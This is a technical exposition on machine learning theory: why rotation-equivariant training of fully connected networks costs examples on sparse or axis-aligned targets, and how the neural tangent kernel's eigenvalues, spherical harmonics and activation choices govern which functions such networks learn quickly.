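### Which training methods keep the symmetry

In the proof, the fully connected first layer ensures that the inputs enter only through the sums a·x. The layers after it can have any design, as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* points out, and only the first layer's initial weights need a distribution that favours no direction. When the data are rotated, the learning rule must rotate the weights in the same way. Isotropic data are needed only to conclude that two directions are equally easy to learn, not for equivariance. Rotating the target alone gives a rotated copy of the whole problem only if rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged.

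Plain gradient descent passes the test for the learning rule, and so does SGD if both runs use the same examples at each step. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, also passes because the previous step is rotated too. An L2 penalty adds a term proportional to a to the gradient, and this term rotates with a.

Other learning rules have smaller or larger symmetries, which Li and colleagues sort as follows. The starting weights in the table are those of the first layer.

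| Change to the inputs that leaves predictions the same | Learning rule | Starting weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the sign of some inputs | AdaGrad, Adam | Symmetric about zero | Any Lp, including L1 |
| Reordering the inputs | AdaGrad, Adam | Independent, same distribution | Any Lp, including L1 |
| Rotating the inputs | SGD, momentum | Independent Gaussian | L2 |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

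Newton's method in effect divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, so changing one input from metres to millimetres would not change its predictions. Adam and AdaGrad scale each weight's step separately according to the size of its past gradients, so their updates depend on the choice of axes. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. In the numerical example above, both weights would fall by 0.1 in both runs, to (0.9, 0.9) in run A and (−0.3, 1.3) in run B. Rotating (0.9, 0.9) by R gives (−0.18, 1.26), so R no longer maps run A's weights to run B's after one step.

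Preprocessing the data can also break the symmetry. Ng notes that re-expressing the data in terms of their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, keeps a method rotationally invariant unless each input is first rescaled to the same variance. Practitioners very often do rescale the inputs, but this changes little on isotropic data, where all the inputs already have nearly the same variance.

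### Why the symmetry costs examples

If a rotation-equivariant learner can learn a task from n examples, it can also learn every rotated copy of that task from n examples. So n must be large when there are many copies that are very different from one another, even if the original task has a very short description.

In Li and colleagues' first example, each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. Suppose no training example has its nonzero entry at position k. The reflection that flips the sign of coordinate k then leaves every training input unchanged, but it turns a test input with +1 at position k into one with −1 there. An equivariant learner must give the same distribution of predictions for both test inputs. Since their labels are opposite, it is wrong on half of such inputs on average.

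With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the positions are missing from the training set, so the error is at least 25%. For d = 1,000, even 1,000 random examples miss about 37% of the positions, so the error is at least 18%. Yet the label is just the sum of the entries, a very smooth function, and a learner that used one shared weight for all positions could learn it from a single example.

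Ng's theorem shows that rotational invariance has a similar disadvantage when only one input is relevant. The label is 1 if the first of n inputs is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The number of examples a good feature-selection method needs grows only as log n. Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant method there is some distribution of inputs for which the number grows at least as fast as n/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. The proof starts from a known result that, for any learner, some rule that splits the input space with a flat boundary and some distribution of inputs require that many examples. Ng then rotates the problem until the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis. Only the first input is now relevant, but the problem is as hard as before for a rotationally invariant method.

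This argument shows that each learner has a hard problem, but the problem may differ between learners. Fully connected networks can be trained with endless combinations of learning rates, schedules and penalties, so Ng's theorem leaves open the possibility that any given problem is easy under some other training recipe. Li and colleagues found a single task that is hard for all such recipes by using standard Gaussian inputs, which have no special orientation to exploit.

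The task has 2d inputs, split into a first half p and a second half q. The label is +1 if the sum of the squares in p is larger than the sum of the squares in q, and −1 otherwise. Replacing p and q with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and it turns the difference between the two sums of squares into 2p·q. This gives a rotated copy of the task in which the label is +1 when p·q is positive. Each d × d rotation U, applied to q alone, gives another copy, in which the label is +1 when p·Uq is positive.

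A d × d rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 4,950 when d = 100. Li and colleagues proved that the number of noticeably different rotated copies grows exponentially with the number of angles. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so n labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ copies. For a fixed error level, n must therefore grow at least as fast as d² for any rotation-equivariant learner, whatever its learning rate or width.

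The number of examples a small convolutional network needs does not depend on d. The network squares every input, adds up the squares within each half, and learns only how to weight the two sums. Li and colleagues showed that gradient descent on its last layer is enough to learn the task. In their experiments on a similar task, fully connected networks performed much worse than convolutional ones on both Gaussian inputs and real photographs.

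The constants in that theorem are unspecified, but a version with real-valued labels has explicit ones. The targets are all the functions α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d², with any coefficients, on standard Gaussian inputs. To reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the target's mean square, an equivariant learner needs at least (1 − ε)d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 451,000, which is close to the number of coefficients in a general quadratic function of 1,000 inputs. This suggests that the number of examples an equivariant learner needs depends on the degree of the target. A convolutional network of the right form needs at most 1,000.

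Part of the problem remains without the rotation symmetry, because Adam still treats all orderings of the inputs alike. Li and colleagues built a task where this is a disadvantage. Each input is a row of d pixels with two white ones, either side by side or with one pixel between them, and the label indicates which. A learner that treats all orderings alike cannot use the fact that some pixels are neighbours. It needs at least d/10 examples to get the error down to 25%, whereas a suitable convolutional network trained on nine examples has a 99% chance of making no errors.

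These disadvantages arise only when the task has a special orientation that some other learner could exploit. Li and colleagues also proved that the best rotation-equivariant learner on a single task does as well as the best learner of any kind on the whole family of rotated copies. This is because randomly rotating the training data, and applying the same rotation to each test input, makes any learner rotation-equivariant.

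### Sparse targets and noisy labels

The simplest target with a special orientation is a single input, f*(x) = x₁. With k examples and no noise, a rotation-equivariant learner has an error of at least about 1 − k/d of the target's variance, because the labels determine only the part of the target's weight vector that lies in the span of the k training inputs. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, the error is at least about 90% of the variance. Someone who suspected that the label was a copy of one input could identify that input from a single Gaussian example by finding the value that matches the label.

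This bound is uninformative once the number of examples k reaches the input dimension d, as it often does in practice. Without noise, ordinary linear regression then finds the target exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues showed in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* that a gap remains if the labels are noisy.

They first proved that, on data with no preferred orientation, a rotation-equivariant learner has the same average loss on a problem as on a randomly rotated version of it. Its loss on the original problem is therefore at least the best loss that any learner could achieve on the rotated version if it knew everything about the problem except which rotation was applied. This lower bound can be calculated.

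In their main example, the training inputs are d mutually perpendicular vectors in random orientation, each repeated m times, so that there are md examples. The label is the first input plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². They proved that the average error of any rotation-equivariant learner, on top of the unavoidable noise, is at least

((d − 1)/d) · τ²/(τ² + m)

With d = 100, m = 10 and τ² = 1, the bound is 0.09 after 1,000 examples, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. Ordinary linear regression has an error of 0.1, so the bound leaves it little room for improvement. Keeping only the largest of the 100 fitted weights and setting the others to zero would reduce the error to about 0.001. Each fitted weight is off by about 0.03 on average, so the one whose true value is 1 is easy to identify, while the errors in the other 99 add up to nearly all of the 0.1.

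In classification, labels can be random even when nobody adds noise to them. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied labels of +1 and −1 whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of the inputs, where only s of the d weights are nonzero. If the learner receives the probabilities themselves, plain logistic regression can recover the weights exactly from more than d examples. Given only the sampled labels, any rotation-equivariant learner has an average loss that exceeds the best possible loss by at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, where n is the number of examples.

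Proving this for the logistic loss was harder than for squared error. With squared error, one can replace the target's random direction with a Gaussian vector and use a known formula. No such shortcut exists for the logistic loss, so Ghosh and colleagues had to analyse directly how uncertain a uniformly random direction remains after n labels.

Ghosh and colleagues compared this with a learner that is not rotation-equivariant. It writes each weight as a product of two numbers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and runs gradient descent on u and v. The effective step for each weight is then proportional to the weight's current size, so weights that start growing grow faster, while the rest stay near zero for a while. They argue that if training stops at the right moment, the excess loss is of order s log d / n. Their stated bound also contains a term that does not shrink with n, about 0.03 in the squared distance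 from the true weights when those have length one, so the theorem falls somewhat short of that rate. The gap doesn't depend on this bound, however, because the best achievable excess loss for sparse logistic regression is already known to be of order s log(d/s) / n. In an experiment with 50 inputs, 5 of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the product version reached a lower error than ordinary logistic regression.

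Both lower bounds assume that the input distribution has no preferred direction. Ghosh and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gaussian inputs whose variance decreased from one coordinate to the next, and the gap persisted. Nobody has yet proved a corresponding bound for such data.

Targets that depend on two inputs require a similar number of examples. *Noise misleads* and its successor concern linear targets, but *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) treats the product of two coordinates on the corners of a cube, which is the two-bit parity problem. Any rotation-equivariant learner given fewer than d/log²d examples of this problem makes mistakes at least 3% of the time. The symmetry accounts for most of this requirement, because there are only about d²/2 pairs of coordinates, so a number of examples proportional to log d is enough to tell which pair matters.

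### Rotating real tables

Randomly rotating the data before training makes any learner rotation-equivariant, so it can also be used to measure how much a method gains from the original axes. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) ran this test in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, which compared methods on 45 datasets with training sets of up to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset. Tree-based methods, such as random forests and XGBoost, outperformed neural networks however many of these settings were included.

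The rotation test used the classification datasets with only numerical columns. Randomly rotating the inputs did not change the accuracy of a fully connected network with residual connections, but it lowered the accuracy of the trees and of a transformer with a separate embedding for each column. The networks now ranked ahead of the trees, reversing the original order. Because the fully connected network's accuracy did not change, the reversal came entirely from the accuracy the other methods lost.

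Much of the loss was linked to useless columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that a tree-based method lost little accuracy when they removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least important. Columns of pure noise hurt the fully connected networks more than they hurt the other methods. Rotation did less damage when the researchers first removed the less important half of the columns. This fits the theory, in which every irrelevant input gives a rotation-equivariant learner more directions to consider. It also fits the finding by Teney, Jiang and colleagues that networks did best on tables when each column first passed through its own learned function, because such functions tie the network to the original columns.

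Rotation explained only part of the trees' lead. Grinsztajn and colleagues also smoothed the training labels, which reduced the trees' accuracy considerably and the networks' very little. The trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks had missed.

The 2022 ranking compared trees with networks trained from scratch on each table. Since then, as *Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (2026) describes, research has shifted towards tabular foundation models, beginning with TabPFN. These are transformers trained on many synthetic tables. Given a new table, they take the labelled rows as context and predict the missing labels without further training. They have done very well on small tables, so it is no longer true in general that trees beat networks on tabular data. Those results are weaker evidence about tables with 10,000 rows or more.

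A random rotation can help these models on data that did not start out as a table. *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them to classify images from a list of numbers that another network computes for each image. The usual method replaces this list with its principal components, a few of which vary a great deal and most of which vary little. The tabular model then rescales every column to the same variance, which makes the weak components, mostly noise, count as much as the strong ones. When there are few labelled images and the method keeps as many components as it can, this rescaling leaves all the labelled images exactly the same distance apart, whatever they show. A random rotation before the rescaling mixes strong and weak components in every column, so the columns have nearly equal variances and the rescaling does little harm. Across 24 image tasks with 50 labelled images per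 class, rotation raised the average AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, from 75.2% to 77.9%.

Each column in a table of ages, weights and prices has its own meaning, which rotation destroys. Columns made from image features have little individual meaning. When a task included both kinds, Qiao and colleagues rotated only the image columns. The symmetry of tabular foundation models reflects the kind of data they were trained on. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that one such model, Mitra, is unaffected by column order by design. In a newer version of TabPFN, setting one group of weights to zero removed most of the dependence on column order without reducing accuracy. These models have, or nearly have, the reordering symmetry that Li and colleagues list for Adam, which leaves each column intact.

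## The kernel's eigenvalues and why whole families of functions share one

Rotational symmetry makes sin(w·x) and sin(v·x) equally easy to learn, but it doesn't determine how easy they are or explain why sin(5w·x) is harder. For very wide networks, both follow from a kernel, a function K(x, x') that measures how strongly a training example at x' influences the prediction at x.

### How one example changes another prediction

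Suppose a network takes one gradient step on a single example x', where its output is too high by e. With the squared error, the step moves the parameters by −2ηe∇f(x'), where ∇f(x') lists how much the output at x' changes per unit change in each parameter. The prediction at some other input x then changes by about

−2ηe K(x, x'), where K(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x')

The kernel is large when the same parameters push both outputs the same way.

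For a single linear unit f(x) = a·x, the gradient at x is x, so K(x, x') = x·x'. In the numerical example of the previous section, a unit with weights (1, 1) gave 3 at the input (2, 1), whose label was 2. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the output at (1, 0) will fall by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, which matches the output with the new weights (0.6, 0.8). The input (1, −2) is perpendicular to (2, 1), so the kernel is zero there and the output stays at −1.

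The linear unit's kernel never changes. In a network with hidden layers the gradients depend on the current weights, so the kernel normally changes as the weights move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that it stops changing in a suitably scaled network of infinite width, and they named the limit the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, work it out for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no offsets:

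f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ cⱼ max(0, aⱼ·x)

Researchers call this a two-layer network, because they count the output as a layer. All its weights start as standard Gaussian numbers.

The factor √(2/m) keeps the kernel nearly fixed during training when m is large. Each of the m units contributes only about 1/√m to the output, but training can push them all in a useful direction at once, so each weight needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by a given amount. As m grows, that movement becomes negligible next to the weight's starting size of about 1. Hardly any units then switch on or off at any input, so the gradients, and therefore the kernel, stay close to their initial values. The kernel is also an average over m random units, so with large m it is nearly the same for every random start. A network that trains with a nearly fixed kernel is in the kernel regime.

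The fixed-kernel theory requires a large width, the right scaling and a small learning rate. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues rely on a theorem in which the number of units grows as the seventh power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require roughly 10²¹ units before other factors. Their own networks had only 4,000 units for 1,001 examples and still behaved much as the theory predicts. That is reassuring for simple targets, but Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, call the fixed kernel the wrong model for targets built up in stages, where ordinary training changes the kernel and does much better.

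### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

Let x and x' be two inputs of length one with an angle θ between them. Each of the network's two kinds of parameter contributes one term to the kernel.

The gradient with respect to a unit's incoming weights aⱼ is √(2/m) cⱼx if the unit is active at x, meaning that aⱼ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. The dot product of two such gradients contains x·x' and is nonzero only if the unit is active at both inputs, so computing the first term requires the probability that a random unit is active at both. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) rotates the axes until both inputs lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, which leaves the distribution of the Gaussian weights unchanged. Whether the unit is active at each input then depends only on the direction of its weight vector within that plane, and every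 direction is equally likely. The unit is active at x for half of the circle of directions and at x' for another half, shifted by θ. The two halves overlap over an angle of π − θ, so the unit is active at both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π).

The second term comes from the output weights cⱼ. It is the average product of the unit's two outputs, and a similar calculation in the plane gives it. With u = x·x' = cos θ, the whole kernel is

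K(x, x') = u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)

κ₀(u) = (π − θ)/π

κ₁(u) = (u(π − θ) + √(1 − u²))/π

The kernel equals 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 for inputs 60 degrees apart, 0.32 for inputs 90 degrees apart, and 0 for opposite inputs. If the hidden units also have offsets that start at zero, the kernel has a third term, κ₀(u).

This formula depends on the two inputs only through their inner product u. Rotating both inputs leaves u unchanged, so K(Rx, Rx') = K(x, x') for every rotation R. This invariance is the kernel counterpart of the equivariance of training runs, and it also holds for deeper networks. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, give the recursion for more layers, in which each layer applies κ₀ and κ₁ to the values from the layer before, so the result is again a function of u. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural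 Networks*, show that for inputs of any length and other activations, the kernel depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. Jin and Wu (2026), in *The Symmetry of Differential Neural Tangent Kernel Under the Orthogonal Group*, extend the invariance to networks trained on their own derivatives as well as their outputs, such as those used to solve differential equations.

### Eigenfunctions, eigenvalues and degeneracy

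With many training examples, the effect of one gradient step is an average over the data. Write e(x) for the error f(x) − f*(x) at every input. One step changes it to

e(x) − 2η · average over x' of K(x, x')e(x')

An eigenfunction is a function φ that this averaging only rescales:

average over x' of K(x, x')φ(x') = λφ(x)

The factor λ is the eigenvalue of φ. If the error is φ, one step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − 2ηλ without changing its shape. Any other error is a sum of eigenfunctions, and each shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that gradient descent on wide two-layer ReLU networks behaves this way.

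Two data points are enough to show the bias towards smooth functions. Suppose the data are two equally common unit inputs 60 degrees apart. The kernel is 2 between a point and itself and 0.94 between the two points. If the error is +1 at both points, its kernel-weighted average is (2 + 0.94)/2 = 1.47 at each, so this function has eigenvalue 1.47. If the error is +1 at one point and −1 at the other, the average is 0.53 at the first and −0.53 at the second, so the eigenvalue is (2 − 0.94)/2 = 0.53. Training therefore corrects the error the points share almost three times as fast as the difference between their errors.

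With isotropic data, the kernel's invariance forces many eigenfunctions to have the same eigenvalue. Suppose φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, and look at the turned function φ(Rx). Its average against the kernel is

average over x' of K(x, x')φ(Rx')

Let z = Rx'. Then K(x, x') = K(Rx, z), and z has the same distribution as x' because the data are isotropic. Averaging K(x, x')φ(Rx') over x' therefore gives λφ(Rx), so φ(Rx) is also an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*. They first find that the products of two coordinates, divided by the input's length, are eigenfunctions. The same then holds for differences of squares without a separate calculation, because rotating x₁x₂ by 45 degrees gives (x₁² − x₂²)/2.

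An eigenvalue is degenerate when several linearly independent eigenfunctions share it, and the number of them is its multiplicity. Any weighted sum of these eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both have eigenvalue λ, so does 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the kernel treats x₁ and the mixture alike.

### One eigenvalue for each degree

When the data are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial in which every term has exactly k factors and whose second derivatives along the axes add up to zero. The coordinates x₁, x₂, … are harmonics of degree 1. Those of degree 2 include the products xᵢxⱼ with i ≠ j and the differences xᵢ² − xⱼ². The sum of all the squares is not one of them, because on the sphere it is the constant 1. On a circle, the harmonics of degree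 k are cos(kθ) and sin(kθ).

The result that ties them to the kernel is the Funk–Hecke formula. For any kernel κ(x·x') and any harmonic Y of degree k,

average over x' of κ(x·x')Y(x') = μₖY(x)

μₖ = average over x' of κ(t)Pₖ(t), with t = x·x'

Here Pₖ is the one-variable Legendre polynomial of degree k for d dimensions, scaled so that Pₖ(1) = 1. For example, P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (dt² − 1)/(d − 1).

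The formula holds because we can average over x' in two stages. The first stage fixes x and averages over all the points x' that have the same inner product t with it. These points form a ring around x, and the kernel has the same value κ(t) everywhere on the ring. The average of Y over the ring is Pₖ(t)Y(x). For degree 1, this is because each point on the ring is tx plus a vector perpendicular to x, and the perpendicular vectors average to zero, so the average of any coordinate is t times that coordinate of x. The second stage averages κ(t)Pₖ(t)Y(x) over all the rings, which gives μₖY(x).

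Nothing in μₖ depends on which harmonic of degree k was chosen. There is one eigenvalue for each degree, and all the harmonics of that degree have it. Their number, the multiplicity, is

N(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, d − 2)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. In 10 dimensions it comes to 10, 54, 210 and 660 for degrees 1 to 4. The 54 are easy to count by hand: there are 45 products of two different coordinates and 10 squares, and one combination of the squares is the constant.

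*Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) uses five polynomials in 10 variables, x₀ to x₉, to show what this means for a fully connected network. All five are harmonics. The eigenvalues in the table come from applying the formula for μₖ to the two-layer ReLU kernel with offsets.

| Degree | Polynomials | Multiplicity | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₉ | 10 | 0.133 |
| 2 | x₀x₁ and x₀x₈ | 54 | 0.0086 |
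| 3 | x₂x₃x₅ | 210 | 0.00028 |
| 4 | x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²) | 660 | 0.000097 |

The network learns them in the order of the table, with x₀x₁ and x₀x₈ tied. If the ten variables were pixels in a row, x₀x₁ would multiply two neighbours and x₀x₈ would multiply two pixels near opposite ends. The distance between pixels makes no difference to a fully connected network, but Xiao shows that a convolutional network's kernel does distinguish the two products. The number of variables doesn't matter either. The degree-4 polynomial involves only x₆ and x₇, but the network learns it after the degree-3 polynomial, which involves three variables.

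### Other isotropic data, and the corners of a cube

Standard Gaussian inputs vary in length as well as direction, so the kernel's eigenfunctions are not exactly the spherical harmonics. For a two-layer ReLU network without offsets in which only the output weights train, Takeuchi and colleagues found that the leading eigenfunctions are the length |x|, the coordinates, and the degree-2 harmonics divided by |x|. Their eigenvalues are about (2d + 1)/4π, 1/4 and 1/(2π(d + 2)). For d = 10 these are 1.67, 0.25 and 0.013, with multiplicities 1, 10 and 54, as on the sphere. These 65 eigenfunctions account for about 98% of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

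The corners of a cube, where each input is +1 or −1, are not isotropic. Yang and Salman proved that the eigenfunctions there are products of subsets of the inputs, and that the eigenvalue depends only on how many inputs are in the product. In the earlier puzzle of 50 switches, three of which control a light, all 19,600 possible sets of three have the same eigenvalue, so nothing in a network with a fixed kernel favours the right set.

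Yang and Salman showed that, for a fixed degree k and a large number of inputs d, all three kinds of data have nearly the same multiplicities and eigenvalues. The multiplicity approaches dᵏ/k!, and the eigenvalue shrinks as c/dᵏ, where c is the k-th derivative of the kernel, as a function of u, at u = 0.

### How a single-direction function splits

A single-direction function g(w·x) is usually not a harmonic, but it has a simple expansion in harmonics. For each degree, there is only one harmonic, up to a constant factor, that varies along w alone, and it is Pₖ(w·x). So

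g(w·x) = Σₖ gₖPₖ(w·x)

gₖ = N(d, k) · average of g(t)Pₖ(t)

where t is the projection of a random input on w. On isotropic data, t has the same distribution for every unit vector w. The weights gₖ therefore depend on the profile g and on the dimension, and not on w.

In 10 dimensions, the profile t³ expands as t³ = 0.25P₁(t) + 0.75P₃(t). If w lies along the first axis, the function is x₁³, while if w weights all ten coordinates equally, the function has 220 terms when written out in coordinates. Both functions have 70% of their variance at degree 1, where the eigenvalue is 0.133, and 30% at degree 3, where it is 0.00028.

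Two functions g(w·x) and g(v·x) have the same amount of variance at each degree, and each degree has one eigenvalue, so the kernel reduces the error on both at the same speeds. The symmetry argument gives the same equivalence of directions, but it can't show which profiles g are easy to learn, and the kernel can. A profile is easy if most of its variance is at degrees with large eigenvalues, as is true of sin(w·x) but not of sin(5w·x).

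### Why the eigenvalues fall with degree

One reason high-degree eigenvalues are small is that many functions share each one, and the eigenvalues have a fixed sum. Counted with multiplicity, they add up to the average of K(x, x), which is 3 for the two-layer kernel with offsets in any number of dimensions. The 660 harmonics of degree 4 in 10 dimensions therefore can't have an eigenvalue above 3/660, or about 0.0045, even if all the other eigenvalues were zero. In 576 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 24 by 24 image, Yang and Salman count about 5 × 10¹¹ eigenfunctions of degree 5, far more than the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet, one of the largest public image collections when they wrote.

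This bound is loose, though, and it doesn't apply on a circle, where every degree above zero has multiplicity 2. There the eigenvalues fall because of the kernel's smoothness. The eigenvalue of cos(kθ) is the average of the kernel times cos(kθ). If the kernel barely changes over one period of the wave, the positive and negative halves cancel almost completely. What survives comes from places where the kernel is not smooth, and the ReLU kernel has one at θ = 0. There κ₀ is 1 − |θ|/π, a peak with a corner, because the share of units that are active at one input and not at the other grows in proportion to the angle between them. As Ganguli and Constantinescu explain, a corner of this kind gives Fourier amplitudes that fall as 1/k². When only the hidden layer trains, the exact formulas that Basri and colleagues derived for the kernel with offsets give

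1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards

(k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k

so that going from degree 10 to degree 20 divides the eigenvalue by about four.

In d dimensions the corresponding rate is 1/kᵈ. Bietti and Mairal proved this for the two-layer ReLU network without offsets, at even degrees. Doubling a high degree divides the eigenvalue by about a thousand in 10 dimensions, compared with four in two dimensions. Most of the difference again comes from the multiplicity. For large k the number of harmonics of degree k grows as kᵈ⁻², so the sum of their eigenvalues falls as 1/k² in every dimension.

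How fast the eigenvalues decay depends on which weights are trained. If the hidden weights stay fixed at their random values and only the output weights are trained, the kernel is κ₁ alone. Its first irregular term near θ = 0 is |θ|³/(3π), which is much smoother than a corner, and the eigenvalues fall as 1/kᵈ⁺². Training the hidden layer therefore weakens the preference for low degrees. Whether that helps depends on the target. Bietti and Bach fitted both kinds of kernel to 50,000 images and tested them on 10,000. On handwritten digits, the output-only kernels classified 98.60 to 98.67% correctly and the full NTKs 98.46 to 98.53%. On images of clothing, the output-only kernels classified 90.75 to 90.89% correctly and the full NTKs 90.50 to 90.65%. Bietti and Bach suggest that these tasks may be smooth enough for the faster decay to help, although the differences are small.

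### What the activation and the depth change

The 1/kᵈ rate comes from the corner, so it disappears when the activation has no kink. Bietti and Bach proved that if the activation is infinitely differentiable, as tanh is, so is the kernel, and the eigenvalues eventually fall faster than any power of k. This fits the results in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, where physicists used small networks to reconstruct smooth functions from very little information. ReLU networks gave rougher functions that matched the known answers less well, so the physicists used only tanh and GELU activations.

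This result describes the eigenvalues as the degree goes to infinity. With a tanh-like activation, the first several can be nearly equal before the steep fall begins. Yang and Salman found that for erf, another S-shaped activation, larger weights and more layers could make the preference for low degrees on the cube arbitrarily weak. In the extreme case, a random network's output resembled white noise. This explains the earlier finding that random tanh networks become complicated when their weights grow and random ReLU networks don't. The output of a very wide random network is a sum of eigenfunctions of the output-only kernel with random coefficients, and the variance of each coefficient is the eigenvalue. In ReLU networks, a few low-degree eigenfunctions account for most of the total variance, whereas with large weights and an S-shaped activation it is spread over nearly all the eigenfunctions.

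Whatever the activation, a higher degree on the cube still never has a larger eigenvalue than a lower degree of the same parity. A fully connected network in the kernel regime can therefore favor the lower of two such degrees or treat them equally, but it can't favor the higher one.

Bietti and Bach proved that the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's NTK fall as 1/kᵈ however many layers the network has. From one layer to the next, the inner product passes through κ₁, which has no corner and hardly changes a small angle. Applying κ₀ to the result then gives the same type of corner as in the two-layer kernel. Only the constant in front grows, as the square of the number of layers. The kernel also gets larger overall, and relative to its size the constant grows in proportion to the number of layers. In their image experiments, going from two layers to five changed the accuracy by at most 0.15 points.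 For a step activation, which is 0 or 1, depth does slow the decay, from 1/kᵈ with two layers towards 1/kᵈ⁻¹ with very many. However, gradient descent can't train the hidden layers of such a network because the gradients there are zero.

Yang and Salman found that depth has a larger effect. Adding layers raises the share of the kernel's total that goes to more complicated functions, up to some best depth, and then lowers it. They saw the same pattern in experiments with actual networks. This is compatible with the earlier result on decay, which concerns the rate at very high degrees, while theirs concerns how the first few degrees divide the total. Yang and Salman argue that only the first few degrees matter for realistic inputs, since no dataset is large enough to detect the eigenvalues of higher degrees in hundreds of dimensions. That seems right for images, but the decay rate is the better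 guide for inputs with two or three dimensions.

### The odd degrees that some networks cannot learn

In the table above, the eigenvalue drops by a factor of 31 from degree 2 to degree 3, then by a factor of less than 3 from degree 3 to degree 4. This is because the degree-3 eigenvalue comes entirely from the offsets. Without offsets, the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network has an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every odd degree from 3 up.

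A short identity shows why:

max(0, s) = s/2 + |s|/2

Each hidden unit computes max(0, a·x), which is a linear function plus an even function, one that has the same value at x and −x. A weighted sum of units is also linear plus even. Harmonics of odd degree change sign between x and −x, so the only odd-degree harmonics the network can produce are those of degree 1. This limits what the network can represent, so adding units or training longer doesn't help.

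Basri and colleagues showed this consequence with functions on a circle. They fitted a network without offsets to 51 points from cos(3θ), keeping the weights of its 2,000 hidden units at their random values and optimizing only the output weights. The network passed through every point but was badly wrong in between, because it could only use even frequencies. The same procedure worked well for cos(4θ). When they trained such networks by gradient descent, with 4,000 units and 1,001 points, 1,800 iterations made no real difference to the error on the odd frequencies. Networks without offsets are therefore an exception to the rule that low frequencies are learned first, since they can easily learn cos(4θ) but cannot learn the slower wave cos(3θ).

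Both sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x) are odd, since sin(−s) = −sin(s). On Gaussian data, a two-layer ReLU network without offsets can therefore learn at most the linear part of each. The linear part makes up most of sin(w·x) but almost none of sin(5w·x).

Adding offsets fixes this. When Basri and colleagues did so by appending a constant to every input, the network learned odd frequencies about as fast as even ones. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that with offsets no eigenvalue is zero, for any number of layers. Adding a second hidden layer also works, even without offsets. Bietti and Bach showed that with three or more layers, the eigenvalues for odd and even degrees are all nonzero and decay at the same rate, because the second hidden layer's inputs don't change sign when x does.

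Practical networks nearly always have offsets or more than one hidden layer, so the gap mostly affects theoretical work. Several proofs that wide networks can fit any training set left out the offsets as a harmless simplification. The proofs are correct because, on a finite set of points, the kernel has no eigenvalues that are exactly zero, only very small ones. The patterns that go with the smallest eigenvalues look like low odd frequencies at the training points. A network fits those patterns with even functions that match the odd ones at the training points but differ from them elsewhere.

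## From eigenvalues to training time and number of examples

On isotropic data, each degree has a single eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues mostly fall as the degree rises. They determine how long a function takes to learn and how many examples it needs, as long as the kernel stays fixed.

### Exponential decay along each eigenfunction

Since each step of gradient descent multiplies the part of the error along an eigenfunction by 1 − 2ηλ, the factor after s steps is (1 − 2ηλ)ˢ. If the steps are small, only the product t = 2ηs matters, so t can serve as a measure of training time. In the limit of infinitely small steps, which theorists call gradient flow, the size c of that part of the error obeys

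dc/dt = −λc, so c(t) = c(0) exp(−λt)

The error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks to 1% of its starting size after a time t = ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ, so an eigenvalue one tenth as large requires ten times as much training. For the two-layer ReLU kernel in 10 dimensions, whose eigenvalues for degrees 1 to 4 were 0.133, 0.0086, 0.00028 and 0.000097, the times are about 35, 540, 16,000 and 47,000.

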